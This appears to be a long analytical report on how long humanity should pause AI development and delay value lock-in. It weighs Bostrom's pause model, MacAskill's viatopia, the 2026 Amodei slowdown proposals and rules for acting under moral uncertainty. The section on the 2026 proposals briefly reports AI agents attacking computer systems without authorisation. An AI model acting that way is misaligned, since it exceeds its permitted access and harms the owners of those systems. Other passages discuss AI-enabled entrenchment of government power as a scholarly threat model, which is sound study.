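However, competition doesn't reliably reward good values. Slave-trading empires won wars, and factory farms drove out gentler competitors by selling cheaper meat. The objection also assumes a strict version of the long reflection, but nothing in MacAskill's account clearly forbids economic growth on Earth.

Entrenchment is still a serious problem for long waits. In the earlier model of moral drift, a society's chance of being right levelled off at 80 percent. If a standstill halved the rate at which people correct wrong values, that limit would fall to 67 percent, and waiting longer would not raise it. A five-year pause would probably change habits of thought too little to matter.

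### How short pauses fail

A pause of months or years avoids most of the difficulties of a centuries-long reflection but has its own. Bostrom lists fourteen ways a pause in AI development, or a campaign for one, could do harm besides delaying the benefits. Many of these harms could happen within a year or two.

Some of the risks of seeking a pause concern credibility. If people pause too early and nothing seems to come of it, they may refuse to pause later, when it would help. If campaigners call for a pause that never happens and no catastrophe follows, the public may ignore the next warning. A campaign can also push AI companies to band together and play down the dangers of AI, or make both sides so hostile that governments can't pass sensible rules.

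Restrictions on development can also fail by moving the danger elsewhere. Developers may continue in secret or under less scrupulous governments. A national security exemption would shift work from civilian companies to the military, with less public oversight and more focus on destructive uses. An international ban could lead some governments to cheat and others to accuse them of it, perhaps leading to conflict.

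A pause can also make resuming AI development more dangerous. If companies stop training new AI systems but engineers keep improving chips and algorithms, the first systems after the pause could be far more powerful than the last ones before it, and people would have had no chance to learn from the stages in between. During the pause, people also remain exposed to the misuse of existing AI and to other dangers that better AI might have reduced.

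Bostrom then compares three kinds of pause. They differ mostly in who can end them.

| Kind of pause | What ends it | Main dangers |
|---|---|---|
| The leading developer gives up part of its lead | A competitor catches up | It may be too short to help much |
| A government imposes a moratorium | A political decision | Bureaucracy, a shift to military work, a ban that lasts too long |
| Many countries agree on a prohibition | A new agreement, or cheating | Permanent abandonment of the technology, or a global enforcement regime that becomes totalitarian |

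He finds the first kind relatively attractive because it ends on its own and needs no new authority. But he estimates that any developer's lead is currently a few months, so developers have little to give up. A pause long enough to matter would probably need government involvement, which brings most of the failures on his list.

Bostrom does not estimate how likely these possibilities are, and some of them assume a badly designed pause. Countries could write a rule that covered military projects or limited the growth of computing power, though either would be harder to agree on. He also mentions possible benefits, such as more money for safety research even if the campaign for a pause fails. His list shows that a short wait can do much more harm than the few deaths or lost resources that a simple model would count.

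### Why the next cohort may wait too

Bostrom warns that a brief moratorium could become a permanent ban, or that governments could keep extending it without ever deciding to make it permanent. Weakness of will is one possible cause. This could also happen without anyone being inconsistent, if the people in charge are always fairly young and healthy. Each cohort would prefer to wait for decades, and by the time the date arrived, a new cohort with its own reasons to wait would have replaced it.

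His formula with a 3 percent time preference shows how this could happen. Suppose safety research has stalled with a 20 percent risk still left, and life after a successful launch would be much longer but no better. A person does best to wait until his own chance of dying in the next year reaches about 0.84 percent, which for most people happens at around 60, and then accept the risk. If leaders always hand over power before that age, each of them sincerely favors a launch but wants it later. None of them launches, so older people outside the government lose their chance at a longer life.

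A later generation that repeats the calculation chooses the same launch year only if its loss from waiting is unchanged. Here, each person loses more by waiting as they age, but the age of the people deciding stays the same. The effect is weaker if life after the launch is better. If it were twice as good, even a healthy 20-year-old would gain by launching at once.

Bostrom thinks that competition between several actors would probably prevent endless postponement. He worries more about a single dominant power or an international body with wide discretion over timing. Stocker and Hanson think a long reflection would need such an arrangement, so stopping rivals from breaking the pause would also make it easier for the pause to go on forever.

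### Extending the wait a little at a time

MacAskill, in Forethought's *Bootstrapping to Viatopia*, suggests that the long reflection could begin with a one-month pause, whereas its critics mostly imagine that humanity would have to commit to thousands of years at the outset. The country that leads in AI would stop developing its most advanced systems for that month. Its leaders may then see that they need another month, and later a few more. Each time, they would decide with the latest information and with better advice from AI systems than anyone has today. A month is also short enough that the leading country might pause alone without losing its lead.

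In his other example, delegates from every country have a month to write a constitution for a world with human-level AI, including rules for dividing up the resources of space. The delegates could adopt a temporary constitution for a year and then negotiate again. The process might finish within months if they trusted AI advisers, or take thousands of years if people insisted on thinking everything through for themselves. Reflection could deepen in the same way, since people who think a little about a decision may realize how much more thought it needs.

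MacAskill takes the idea from its unpleasant counterpart, "lock-in escape velocity". Suppose the leaders of a world government can be fairly sure of staying in power for ten years. They use that time to secure another 20 years, and those 20 to secure 40. Their rule could become permanent without anyone planning it, and the point of no return may pass long before anyone could enforce their rule indefinitely. He thinks it is already possible to reach this escape velocity.

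Both processes depend on the odds of getting the next extension. If a pause began at one month and each new term were twice as long as the last, 16 renewals would take it past 10,000 years. The pause would get through all 16 about 19 percent of the time if each renewal had a 90 percent chance of success, and about 85 percent of the time if each had a 99 percent chance. Fixed monthly terms would let people correct a mistake sooner but would need about 120,000 renewals, so even a very small chance of failure at each one would probably end the pause early.

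Short terms deal with the vetoes that worry Hanson. If the pause lapses unless people renew it, a small group can't keep it going by refusing to end it. But a small group that wants to race could block the renewal instead. After a few extensions, the leading country would also use up its lead and need its rivals to join. Each renewal would give the failures Bostrom describes another chance to occur, though starting small makes it easier to stop if one does.

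It is harder to tell a period of reflection that keeps getting extended from a regime that is prolonging its own rule. A convention that writes a constitution for one year, then for two, then for four, is doing what MacAskill's entrenched rulers do, even if its members sincerely believe each time that the world needs more time to think. The convention would be easier to trust if outsiders, including those with the most to lose from further delay, could refuse the next term.

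## Relieving present harms before making irreversible choices

People who are old, ill or poor lose the most from a long period of reflection, and they would have less reason to resist it if help reached them first. Some of that help requires no decision about the values of the far future. For each benefit, it matters whether people can have it without settling those values, and whether a later generation could reverse the choice.

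### Benefits that can come first

Poverty is the easiest harm to relieve before making irreversible choices, because a government can start sending people money next month and stop the month after. Giving each of the 811 million people below the World Bank's line the full $3 a day would cost about $890 billion a year, less than 1 percent of world output. War and bad government would keep some of the money from arriving, but people can tackle both without locking in values. The main danger is dependence. If one country's machines produced most of the world's income, people who lived on its payments could hardly refuse its terms.

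Most medicine is nearly as easy to reverse, since patients can stop taking a drug. A genetic change that children inherit would be much harder to undo. Treatments for ageing would save the most lives, but they could also entrench rulers and existing values. At the death rate Bostrom assumes after a successful launch of superintelligence, a ruler would have a 93 percent chance of living another century. Death has ended many dictatorships, and younger generations have brought about many changes in moral opinion, so longer lives could slow the learning that a period of reflection is meant to allow. Term limits could keep rulers from holding power that long. It is harder to think of a substitute for new generations, though people who stay healthy may also keep changing their minds for longer.

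Governments can also ban cages now and allow them again later. The possibility of repeal is a drawback for the animals, since a ban with a 2 percent chance of repeal each year lasts 50 years on average. A permanent ban would remove the option of bringing cages back, but that option is worth something only if people might use it, and a society that has managed without cages for a century may never want them again. However, people have felt just as sure of many moral rules that their descendants dropped. Large interventions in nature are riskier than a permanent ban, because nobody can restore an extinct species that turns out to matter.

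Settling other stars is hard to undo and would do almost nothing for people now alive. Andromeda, the nearest large galaxy, is about 2.5 million light years away, so someone with 1,400 years to live would never hear from a settler there. A society that stayed at home would not run short of energy soon either. Humanity uses about 20 trillion watts, and the sun emits about 20 trillion times as much. Energy use would take about a thousand years to match the sun's output if it grew 3 percent a year, but less than 120 years if AI raised that growth to 30 percent. With that faster growth, the question of settlement would come up much sooner.

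A final division of resources is irreversible by definition. But people need some rule about who may use what, or they will fight over it, and a temporary rule can prevent most of the fighting. For example, a company could lease part of the solar system for 20 years instead of owning it. But nobody will invest in a project that takes 50 years to pay off if the lease ends in 20.

Medicine is the hardest of these benefits to separate from lock-in, because the treatments that would save the most people may come only from AI systems powerful enough to fix values permanently.

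### Reaching the capability, then pausing

Bostrom handles this problem by dividing the wait into two parts, before and after a developer could deploy a superintelligence. He expects safety research to go much faster at the start of the second part, when researchers can study the real system and get its help. He calls this fast progress a "safety windfall" and assumes that it soon runs out.

In one of his scenarios, the capability exists today. The risk falls at a rate of 70 percent a year for the first 3.6 months, 25 percent for the next year, 5 percent for the five years after that, and 2 percent from then on. An initial risk of 50 percent falls to 35 percent after 3.6 months, 26 percent after 1.3 years and 20 percent after 6.3 years. The best pause usually ends at one of these three dates, because the level of risk people should accept jumps when learning slows abruptly.

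The windfall is also why Bostrom recommends reaching the capability quickly. Suppose that development would normally take ten years, that the risk of everyone dying starts at 50 percent, and that safety work during those years cuts it by 5 percent a year. If people could skip the ten years, the best choice in his model would be to do so, pause for 1.3 years and launch at a risk of 26 percent. If they let development take its course and then paused for 1.3 years, they would launch ten years later at a risk of 16 percent. The model's best choice therefore adds ten percentage points of risk to save ten years. On an impersonal view this is a very bad trade, since a ten-year delay loses only about a hundred-millionth of all value.

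The advice depends heavily on the size of the windfall. In Bostrom's scenarios, the danger falls by 48 percent in the first 1.3 years with the finished system. At 5 percent a year, that would take almost 13 years. He gives good reasons to expect faster learning at that stage, but no measurements. All eight of his scenarios use the same two rates for the windfall, so they don't test his most important assumption.

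Competition could also cut the pause short. Bostrom thinks the leading developers have a lead of a few months, which is enough for the first stage of the windfall but not the second. One reader of the forum version expected people to quote "swift to harbor" as a case for speed despite the paper's disclaimers. The slogan is easy to use that way because a company may need its rivals' help to slow down but not to move fast.

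### If people stop dying first

Bostrom then asks how the best pause changes if death rates shift before deployment. The table gives his results for the case where the capability already exists. He assumes that life after a successful launch is twice as good as life now, that extra years have diminishing value and, except in the last column, that people have a time preference of 3 percent a year.

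| Risk when the pause begins | Death rate doubles | Death rate stays at 1 in 40 | Death rate falls to 1 in 1,400 | Same fall, time preference of 1.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.9 months | 3.6 months | 4.9 months | 1.3 years |
| 20% | 6.6 months | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 5.1 years |
| 50% | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 6.3 years | 14.9 years |
| 80% | 2.6 years | 6.3 years | 18 years | 33.8 years |
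| 95% | 5 years | 6.3 years | 24.7 years | 41.2 years |

So lowering the death rate makes the best pause longer, but often not by much. One reason is that safety work has already made its quick gains. Another is that a 3 percent time preference now causes a far greater loss than a death rate of one in 1,400, as the last column shows.

People could change their plans before the death rate fell. Bostrom imagines that they become confident that age-related decline will be 90 percent slower within five years. If they then waited 50 years, they would face five years at today's death rate and 45 years at a tenth of it, which is about the same total risk as nine and a half years at today's rate.

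He doubts that a medical breakthrough will come before superintelligence. New treatments must pass long trials and then reach billions of people, while nearly finished AI systems could quickly help someone make a biological weapon or start a major war. If death rates change sharply around that time, he expects them to rise, which is a reason to keep the pause short. He finds a medical breakthrough more plausible if superintelligence is still decades away.

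If it did happen, launching would no longer add years to anyone's life and could only make those years better. Suppose the death rate is *m* both before and after the launch, and *s* is the quality of life before it as a share of the quality after it. With the learning rate *r* and time preference ρ, the version of Bostrom's model without diminishing value then gives the threshold

*p** = (1 − *s*)(*m* + ρ)/(*m* + ρ + *r*)

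This formula is the stopping rule with the threshold multiplied by 1 − *s*, the share of a good life that people still lack. If they lack nothing, the threshold is zero, and people now alive have no reason to take any risk. The next table shows this report's own calculations from the formula for a risk that starts at 50 percent and falls 10 percent a year, with *m* at one in 1,400.

| Life after the launch | Best wait without time preference | Best wait with a 3% time preference |
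|---|---|---|
| 10% better | 64 years | 30 years |
| Twice as good | 47 years | 14 years |
| Ten times as good | 42 years | 9 years |

With ordinary mortality, the waits in the middle row would be about nine and seven years. Someone with 1,400 years ahead of her loses little by spending 47 of them in a world half as good as it could be. Once living people have stopped dying, waiting mainly delays the improvement in their lives, and how much that matters depends on how impatient they are.

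Low mortality also weakens the argument for reaching the capability quickly. In the example above, where people could skip ten years of development, someone with a 3 percent time preference who expects life to become twice as good would do slightly better to let the ten years pass if mortality were low. Other dangers would also matter more. A 0.1 percent yearly risk of catastrophe is small compared with today's death rate, but larger than a death rate of one in 1,400 a year.

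### The 2026 proposals to slow AI

In the autumn of 2026, the AI industry argued about much shorter delays. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which calls on companies to improve their models more slowly. His reasons are that AI was doing more and more of the work of building the next AI, and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had recently attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He thinks "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if researchers use the time to make AI safer. He proposes putting outside evaluators inside each company, then coordinating among companies in democracies, and finally seeking agreements with authoritarian governments. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step.

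Amodei doesn't want to stop development, partly because of the deaths from delay that Bostrom counts. He believes AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years, and his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Even so, a delay of one or two years is easy to justify on a person-affecting view. At current death rates, about 1.5 percent of people now alive will die within two years. Even if an earlier launch would have saved all of them, a two-year delay would be worth it for people now alive if it cut the risk of catastrophe from 10 percent to below about 8.6 percent.

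The harder question is whether researchers would learn enough in that time. Amodei thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. He now calls current models a gold mine of insight. His reasoning resembles Bostrom's windfall argument, but he would take the extra time before models become critically capable, while Bostrom would take most of it afterwards. Who is right depends on how closely today's models resemble critically capable ones.

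On 30 November Amodei followed up with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), an outline for legislation. Its most specific idea is a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company could use a much more capable new model to improve later ones. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* notes that safety work would be exempt. Anthropic will try a 14-day wait and has delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei presents both as experiments, not permanent commitments.

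These measures would delay AI progress by much less than a year. The next day, Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project published estimates in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026). He projects that a 60-to-90-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months, generously assuming that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. A 14-day wait would delay the first milestone by about two weeks and the second by about four. The six-week training delay would hold back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. All these figures are medians of very wide ranges.

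Lifland's larger objection is that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the United States' lead over China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and then try to negotiate an international deal, partly because the pause would help convince China that the offer is serious. Häggström had compared Amodei's September plan to slowing a car from 90 to 50 kilometers an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when the driver ought to stop. After the November essay, he wrote in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026) that 85 would have been a fairer figure than 50. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want Congress to ban superintelligent AI permanently.

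Others object to any slowdown. Blaze Media's *America doesn't need Dario Amodei's permission to build* (2026), an opinion column, argues that large companies can afford new rules more easily than newcomers, and that an international regime could import other countries' limits on speech. It also notes that OpenAI, where Amodei was then research director, withheld the full version of GPT-2 in 2019, fearing misuse, and that the model looks primitive today. That is a fair reason to ask for evidence, but a false alarm about a weak model is a poor guide to the danger of systems that have since broken into real companies.

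Governments were not keen either. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected the September plan, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins". The Chinese newspaper Global Times called it an attempt to hold back China's AI and keep the country out of global governance. The newspaper had some grounds for suspicion, because Amodei wants any slowdown to leave the United States and its allies ahead (The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*).

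### Slowing AI without postponing lock-in

A slower AI industry could still bring about a lock-in. Amodei's principles for legislation deal with how safely companies build their systems and how fast they improve them. A company could satisfy all these principles with a system that faithfully obeys one government, which could then use it to make its own rule permanent. Amodei also wants society to have more time to discuss how people use the technology, but extra time improves a choice of values only if people spend it thinking about values. Meanwhile, millions of people keep taking moral advice from existing chatbots.

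A society could develop AI as fast as it was willing to, use it to cure diseases and end poverty, and still forbid anyone to launch self-copying probes or write a constitution that nobody can amend. Slowing AI itself would delay the cures along with the dangers. Anyone who cares mainly about people now alive should therefore consider delaying lock-in much less harmful than delaying AI, wherever one can be delayed without the other.

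A permanent ban on superintelligence would block one route to lock-in, but it would also give up any benefits that only superintelligence can provide. A later Congress could restore the option only by repealing the law. If other countries had joined a tightly enforced ban by then, repeal in one country might not be enough.

### Commitments that expire and resources held back

One way to act early without deciding permanently is to give each decision an expiry date. In 1898 Britain leased most of the territory of Hong Kong from China for 99 years. It returned the leased land in 1997, along with the part it held outright, which could hardly have functioned on its own. Bostrom's example of a limited agreement works the same way. If American and Chinese AI projects were about equally advanced and close to building dangerous systems, both governments could suspend large training runs for a fixed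 period, and inspectors could check that the biggest computing centers stood idle.

An expiry date on a temporary power works only if people can enforce it. The United States Congress set many surveillance powers in the Patriot Act of 2001 to lapse after about four years, then repeatedly renewed them, some until 2020. Renewal by an elected legislature is legitimate, but it shows how easily a temporary power becomes normal. The term must also be shorter than the time its holder needs to become impossible to remove. If a government with loyal machines could make itself safe from removal within five years, a ten-year term would end too late. Programming the machines to hand over power on a set date might work, but it would lock that date into them as one more value.

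Another design is to decide now how to use a small share of resources and leave the rest undecided. This suits people who disagree about waiting, because they want very different things. People alive today could do extremely well on a tiny fraction of what exists. Suppose they permanently claimed the whole Milky Way, about a dozen stars each. That would commit only one of the 20 billion galaxies that Ord counts as reachable, and more than one galaxy recedes out of reach in each year of waiting. The claim would achieve nearly everything that matters on a person-affecting view, with almost no loss on an impersonal view.

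The reserve would be hard to guard. Governments have protected Antarctica in a similar way, with a 1959 treaty that froze all territorial claims and a later agreement that banned mining and allows countries to request a review from 2048. But Antarctica is cold, remote and not yet worth fighting over. People who settled one galaxy would have the means to take the next, and anyone strong enough to stop them could take it too. The value of a reserve also depends on the process that eventually divides it. If the same few people control both the settled galaxy and that process, holding back the rest only delays their choice.

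### Viatopia as a goal

MacAskill's viatopia is the most general of these designs. His essay *Viatopia* (Forethought, 2026) presents it as a stop on the way to an excellent future. He compares it to the situation of a teenager who has little idea what to do with her life but knows that a good education will keep her options open.

He contrasts this aim with two others. Utopians design an ideal society and try to build it. MacAskill thinks their record is so poor that any utopia people designed today would probably look abhorrent to their descendants. Protopians (the futurist Kevin Kelly's term) reject grand designs and solve the most urgent problems one by one. Relieving present harms first sounds a lot like protopianism, which MacAskill warns might lead people to take short-term wins at the expense of humanity's long-term flourishing. His example is whether to speed up AI to cure disease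 or slow down to gain wisdom and security. He thinks protopianism alone can't settle this, and he doesn't settle it in the essay either.

It does offer a provisional list of things that would help a society whatever future its members want, modelled on the philosopher John Rawls's "primary goods", which any rational person wants. The list includes material abundance, scientific knowledge, a very low risk of catastrophe and the ability to avoid war. Abundance and better medicine would also end much of the poverty and disease that make waiting so harmful, so on this account relieving present harms is part of preparing for a good choice. The list is less useful for deciding the order in which to pursue these goods when the quickest route to abundance is also the most dangerous.

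MacAskill also wants a viatopia to keep a wide variety of futures possible, and to be stable enough that nobody can easily overturn its structures. These two conditions are in tension. If a simple majority could rewrite the rules, one bad election might end the viatopia, but if every change needed unanimous consent, any mistake in the rules would be permanent. A rule between these extremes may work, but people would have to choose it before their reflection had taught them much, and then make it hard to change.

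### When small steps add up

Designs like these help only if people can tell which steps are irreversible, and a long series of reversible steps can together become irreversible. Suppose a government hands one task after another to AI systems, with each task relying on the last, and taking back any single task would cost 1 percent of a year's national income. At each step, officials can truthfully say that they could undo it for 1 percent, but by the fiftieth step, undoing them all would cost half a year's income.

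Besides the expense, lost expertise can make it hard to go back. In the first few years, the civil servants who used to collect the taxes or plan the army's supplies could return to their desks. After 25 years, most of them have retired and hardly anyone remembers how the work is done. A better test would count the total cost of going back to the start and rule out any step that pushed it above a limit. But officials would have to estimate that total and would be tempted to guess low. The limit would also slow useful changes, in line with Hanson's objection to the long reflection.

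Deploying very capable AI may be a series of this kind. Bostrom concedes in a footnote that there may be no single launch, and that people may instead gradually adopt more capable systems and build them into the economy. He thinks his conclusions should still apply in that case. They may apply to safety, since people can test each new system before they rely on it, but they seem less likely to apply to lock-in, because power can shift a little with each adoption without anyone ever having to decide who should end up with it. His paper does not address which countries and people gain most from the technology.

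The pause between capability and deployment has a similar gap. A developer that keeps a new system from the public can still use it to design chips, plan strategy or build the next system, and could pull far ahead before release. Amodei's waiting period covers only the last of these uses. To postpone lock-in as well, the pause would have to stop the developer, and any government behind it, from using the system to gain lasting power over others. That would be harder to check, because an inspector can more easily see whether a company is training a new model than whether its leaders are using the current one to plan strategy.

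## Choosing a delay when unsure which moral view is right

Suppose a choice of values made today has even odds of going wrong, and each year of reflection removes a tenth of the remaining error. By the earlier calculations, someone who counts only people now alive should wait about nine years. Someone with an impersonal view, for whom the main loss from waiting is a 0.1 percent yearly risk of catastrophe, should wait about 38 years. Many people think either view might be right. Studying ethics may be well worth doing, but people die and risks build up in the meantime, so they need a way to pick a date while still unsure.

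### What each view loses at the other's date

The table shows the average share of attainable value that would be secured after each length of delay. The figures were calculated for this report from the earlier formulas and are not published estimates. The person-affecting column uses Bostrom's formula and gives expected years of life as a share of the 1,400 years that certain success today would bring.

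| Wait | Chance of error when choosing | Share secured, person-affecting view | Share secured, impersonal view |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 years | 19% | 65% | 80% |
| 16 years | 9% | 62% | 89% |
| 38 years | 0.9% | 40% | 95% |

Lengthening the delay from nine years to 38 loses 25 percentage points by the person-affecting standard, since average life expectancy falls from about 909 years to 561, and gains 15 points by the impersonal standard. A 16-year delay loses only three points by the first standard and gains nine by the second, because missing the best date by a few years makes little difference.

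### Following the likeliest view

The simplest rule is to act on the moral view one thinks is most likely to be right. Greaves and Ord (2017), in *Moral Uncertainty About Population Axiology*, call this rule My Favourite Theory. (A population axiology ranks outcomes that may contain different numbers of people.) They object that if someone has only 10 percent confidence in her favorite theory, the rule may lead her to choose an option she is 90 percent sure is much worse than another.

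Newberry and Ord (2021) explain in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* that the rule's recommendation also depends on how people count theories. Suppose someone gives the person-affecting view 40 percent and splits the other 60 equally among three impersonal views that value additional people slightly differently. The person-affecting view is then her favorite, so she waits nine years. If she treats the three as versions of one view, she waits 38 years. It seems arbitrary for the delay to depend on how she groups the views.

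An alternative to following one's favorite theory is to choose the option most likely to be permissible. Newberry and Ord give the example of Kira, who is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. She has 40 percent credence that only human welfare matters, 30 percent that vertebrates matter too, 10 percent that all animals do, and 20 percent that eating pork is always wrong. Her favorite theory favors the pie, but the linguine is most likely to be permissible, at 50 percent. Neither rule accounts for how much is at stake. The curry would give Kira slightly less pleasure if only humans matter, whereas the other dishes may involve killing animals that matter morally.

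### Weighing the views by expected value

A third rule treats moral doubt like doubt about the weather. One multiplies the value of each option on each view by one's credence in that view, adds up the results and picks the highest total. With a credence of *q* in the impersonal view and the rest in the person-affecting one, the 38-year wait beats the nine-year wait when

0.155 · *q* > 0.249 · (1 − *q*)

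which is true when *q* is above about 62 percent. Someone who can pick any date will usually do better with one in between. At even credence, the best wait is about 16 years.

This calculation assumes that a percentage point lost on one view matters as much as a percentage point lost on the other. Neither view supports that assumption. Greaves and Ord describe several ways to put views on a common scale.

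Content-based comparisons start from what the views have in common. Both views give the same value to an extra year for a living person and differ only on whether other people's years count as well, so years of life can serve as the common unit. The longer wait takes roughly 350 years of life expectancy from each of about eight billion people, or 2.8 trillion years in total. If humanity would otherwise last a million years, with seven billion new people each century living a hundred years each, a 15-percentage-point higher chance of that future is worth about 390 times as many years.

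Structural comparisons ignore the views' content and give each view equal influence, for instance by making the gap between the best and worst options the same size on both views. The answer then depends on which options people include. The next table, also calculated for this report, shows how much the choice of scale affects the answer.

| Scale on which the two views count equally | Credence in the impersonal view above which 38 years beats nine |
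|---|---|
| Best and worst of these two waits | 50% |
| Share of all attainable value | 62% |
| Best and worst of all possible waits, including waiting forever | 71% |
| Years of life, with 70 trillion future people | 1 in 390 |
| Years of life, with a settled supercluster (10³⁰ lives) | under one in a billion billion |

Under the structural method, adding the option of waiting forever moves the threshold from 50 to 71 percent, even though nobody on either side wants that option. Greaves and Ord count this kind of dependence on which options are included as a drawback of the method, but the alternative of including every conceivable option would be hard to define. The method's advantage is that it works even for theories with nothing in common.

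Greaves and Ord mention two other possibilities. The first is that each moral theory already comes with a scale that is valid across theories. There would then be many versions of the person-affecting view, some of which treat a death as far worse than others do. Someone could defend the nine-year wait by adopting a version on which every year of a living person's life matters a thousand times more. Greaves and Ord call such inflated theories "hysterical" and think it reasonable to give them very low credence. The second possibility is that there is no correct scale, and each person has to settle on one, much as people settle on their own starting probabilities.

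Years of life seems the best-justified scale for comparing these two views, because people on both sides already use it. But anyone who accepts that scale is more or less committed to the date that is best under the impersonal view, unless her credence in that view is very low.

### Whether the largest stakes should decide

Greaves and Ord show that this happens in many choices about population. They compare the Total View, which adds up the well-being of everyone who ever lives, with rivals such as theories based on average well-being and theories that count only people who already exist. As the number of future people grows, the stakes on the Total View grow without limit, while the stakes on these rivals stay bounded. Any credence in the Total View, however small, therefore eventually dominates the calculation.

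They then ask whether real populations are large enough. In one example, the present generation gives up 0.1 percent of its lifetime well-being to reduce the chance of imminent extinction by one in 100,000. If the future lasts a million years, the Total View's stake is 99 times that of the person-affecting view, so a credence of about 1 percent in the Total View is enough to justify the sacrifice. In another example, people accept a 10 percent lower quality of life for a century to start settling 100,000 planets, and a credence of about one in 100 million is enough. These results use the content-based scale. They say that structural scales are more complex and "all bets are off".

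The obvious objection is fanaticism, which means letting a theory one barely believes decide everything because so much would be at stake if it were true. Greaves and Ord take this objection seriously. Nobody should set cats on fire because of a tiny credence that doing so is enormously good. Nor should anyone hand a wallet to an unarmed stranger who claims secret powers and promises an arbitrarily large reward, a case known as Pascal's Mugging. But people insure their houses against fires they think very unlikely, and a rule that forbade this would be a bad one.

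They consider their population cases closer to house insurance, for two reasons. An honest inquirer should probably give at least 1 percent credence to the Total View or theories like it. The results also mostly overturn mild preferences, since few people feel strongly against preventing extinction. They add that rejecting the expected-value rule would still not be unreasonable, though nobody has a fully worked-out and plausible replacement.

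The first reason also applies to the timing of lock-in, because one in 390 is well below 1 percent. The second applies poorly, because giving up 0.1 percent of one's well-being is a small sacrifice, whereas waiting 38 years instead of nine would cut living people's life expectancy by more than a third. Many of them would have more than a mild preference against that.

A large future population can also weaken the case for a long wait. Some theories hold that adding a person improves the world only if that person's life is better than a critical level, which may be well above that of a life barely worth living. Someone who gives such theories much credence, and who expects the future to hold huge numbers of mediocre lives, may find that the largest stakes count against bringing that future about. The argument for a long wait therefore depends on future people living well, which reflection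 during the wait is supposed to make more likely.

### A parliament of views

Bostrom (2009) proposed a different rule, which he called a kind of metaphor that is probably not exactly correct. Each moral theory sends delegates to an imaginary parliament, and the number of delegates is proportional to one's credence in the theory. The delegates negotiate and vote, and one does what they decide. In defense of his 2026 paper, Bostrom said that the person-affecting view might be one faction in this parliament. One reader replied that the faction seemed to have staged a coup, because a cooperative parliament would have framed the paper more cautiously.

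Newberry and Ord turn the metaphor into a procedure. After a period of bargaining, each delegate casts one vote, believing that a lottery will then give each option a chance of winning equal to its share of the votes. Delegates with a 90 percent majority therefore expect a 10 percent chance of losing, which gives them a reason to offer the minority something. In fact the option with the most votes wins, because a lottery might pick an option that hardly anyone supports. Real legislators would realize that there was no lottery, but these delegates are imaginary, so they can be assumed to believe in it.

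Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2024), in *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, leave out the voting and use a standard solution to bargaining problems that goes back to the mathematician John Nash. Applied to the date of lock-in, it picks the wait *t* that maximizes

(*P*(*t*) − *P*₀)^(1−*q*) · (*I*(*t*) − *I*₀)^*q*

*P* and *I* are the values of the delay on the person-affecting and impersonal views, and *P*₀ and *I*₀ are the corresponding values if the negotiation fails. Multiplying all the values on one view by a billion multiplies every result by the same factor and leaves the best date unchanged, so the two views don't need a common scale.

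Suppose that if the talks fail, a lottery weighted by credence picks a delay of either nine or 38 years. The table compares the rules, with expected value measured in shares of attainable value.

| Credence in the impersonal view | Likeliest view | Expected value | Bargain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 years | 10 years | 11 years |
| 50% | no answer | 16 years | 19 years |
| 90% | 38 years | 30 years | 33 years |

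With equal credence in the two views, the bargain secures 59 percent of attainable value on the person-affecting view and 91 percent on the impersonal one. Both do better than under the lottery, which would secure 53 and 88 percent on average. If failed talks led to an immediate choice instead, the impersonal side would have more to lose, and the agreed delay would shrink to a little under 13 years.

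A parliament could do better still by settling several questions together. Person-affecting delegates might accept a later lock-in in exchange for medicine and early relief, which they care about most and the others can grant without giving up much. But the more questions the parliament settles together, the harder it is to work out what the delegates would agree to. If it takes the questions one at a time, delegates can't give way on a minor question to win on an important one, and they may end up with a series of decisions that every side likes less than another available series.

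Majority votes can also produce cycles, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. This shouldn't happen in a vote on the date alone, since each view here has one best date and assigns less value to dates further from it in either direction. It could happen once delegates vote on packages that combine the date with other issues. Newberry and Ord say that some such defect is almost unavoidable in a rule that avoids fanaticism. They cite a proof by Nick Beckstead that any rule for choosing under uncertainty must be reckless, too timid, or inconsistent across choices.

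It is also unsettled whether bargaining is better than expected value. In their 2019 draft, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt found bargaining somewhat less prone to fanaticism but tentatively preferred expected value. In the published version, they report that expected value with a structural scale has many of the same attractions as bargaining, and they leave open which is better. The table also gives little reason to prefer either, since its last two columns never differ by more than about three years.

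### The claims of people who die during the wait

All these rules compare outcomes as a whole. Greaves and Ord state that they study only which outcomes are better, and that a moral theory may also limit what people are allowed to do to bring about the better one. Such a limit might protect people who would lose a good outcome if the wait were longer.

At a death rate of one in 40 a year, about 20 of every 100 people now alive will die within nine years, whichever date is chosen. Another 41 will die between the ninth year and the thirty-eighth, and the longer wait deprives each of them of an 81 percent chance of a very long life. The remaining 39 will live to see either date, and the longer wait raises their chance of a very long life from 81 to 99 percent.

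The philosopher T. M. Scanlon imagines a television technician trapped under equipment that gives him painful shocks. His rescuers can free him only by interrupting a World Cup match. Scanlon thinks they should do so however many millions are watching, because no single viewer loses anything comparable. The 38-year wait is hard to justify person by person in this way, because each of the 41 loses more than four times what each of the 39 gains. And if a bad choice means extinction, the future people who make the impersonal stakes so large would never exist, so none of them could complain about a hasty choice.

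The argument is weaker when people would survive a bad lock-in, because its victims could complain. Another problem is that an early launch in Bostrom's model exposes everyone to a 19 percent chance of death, including younger people who would rather wait. A dying person has a strong claim to treatment, but that doesn't obviously entitle them to have others run this risk for it.

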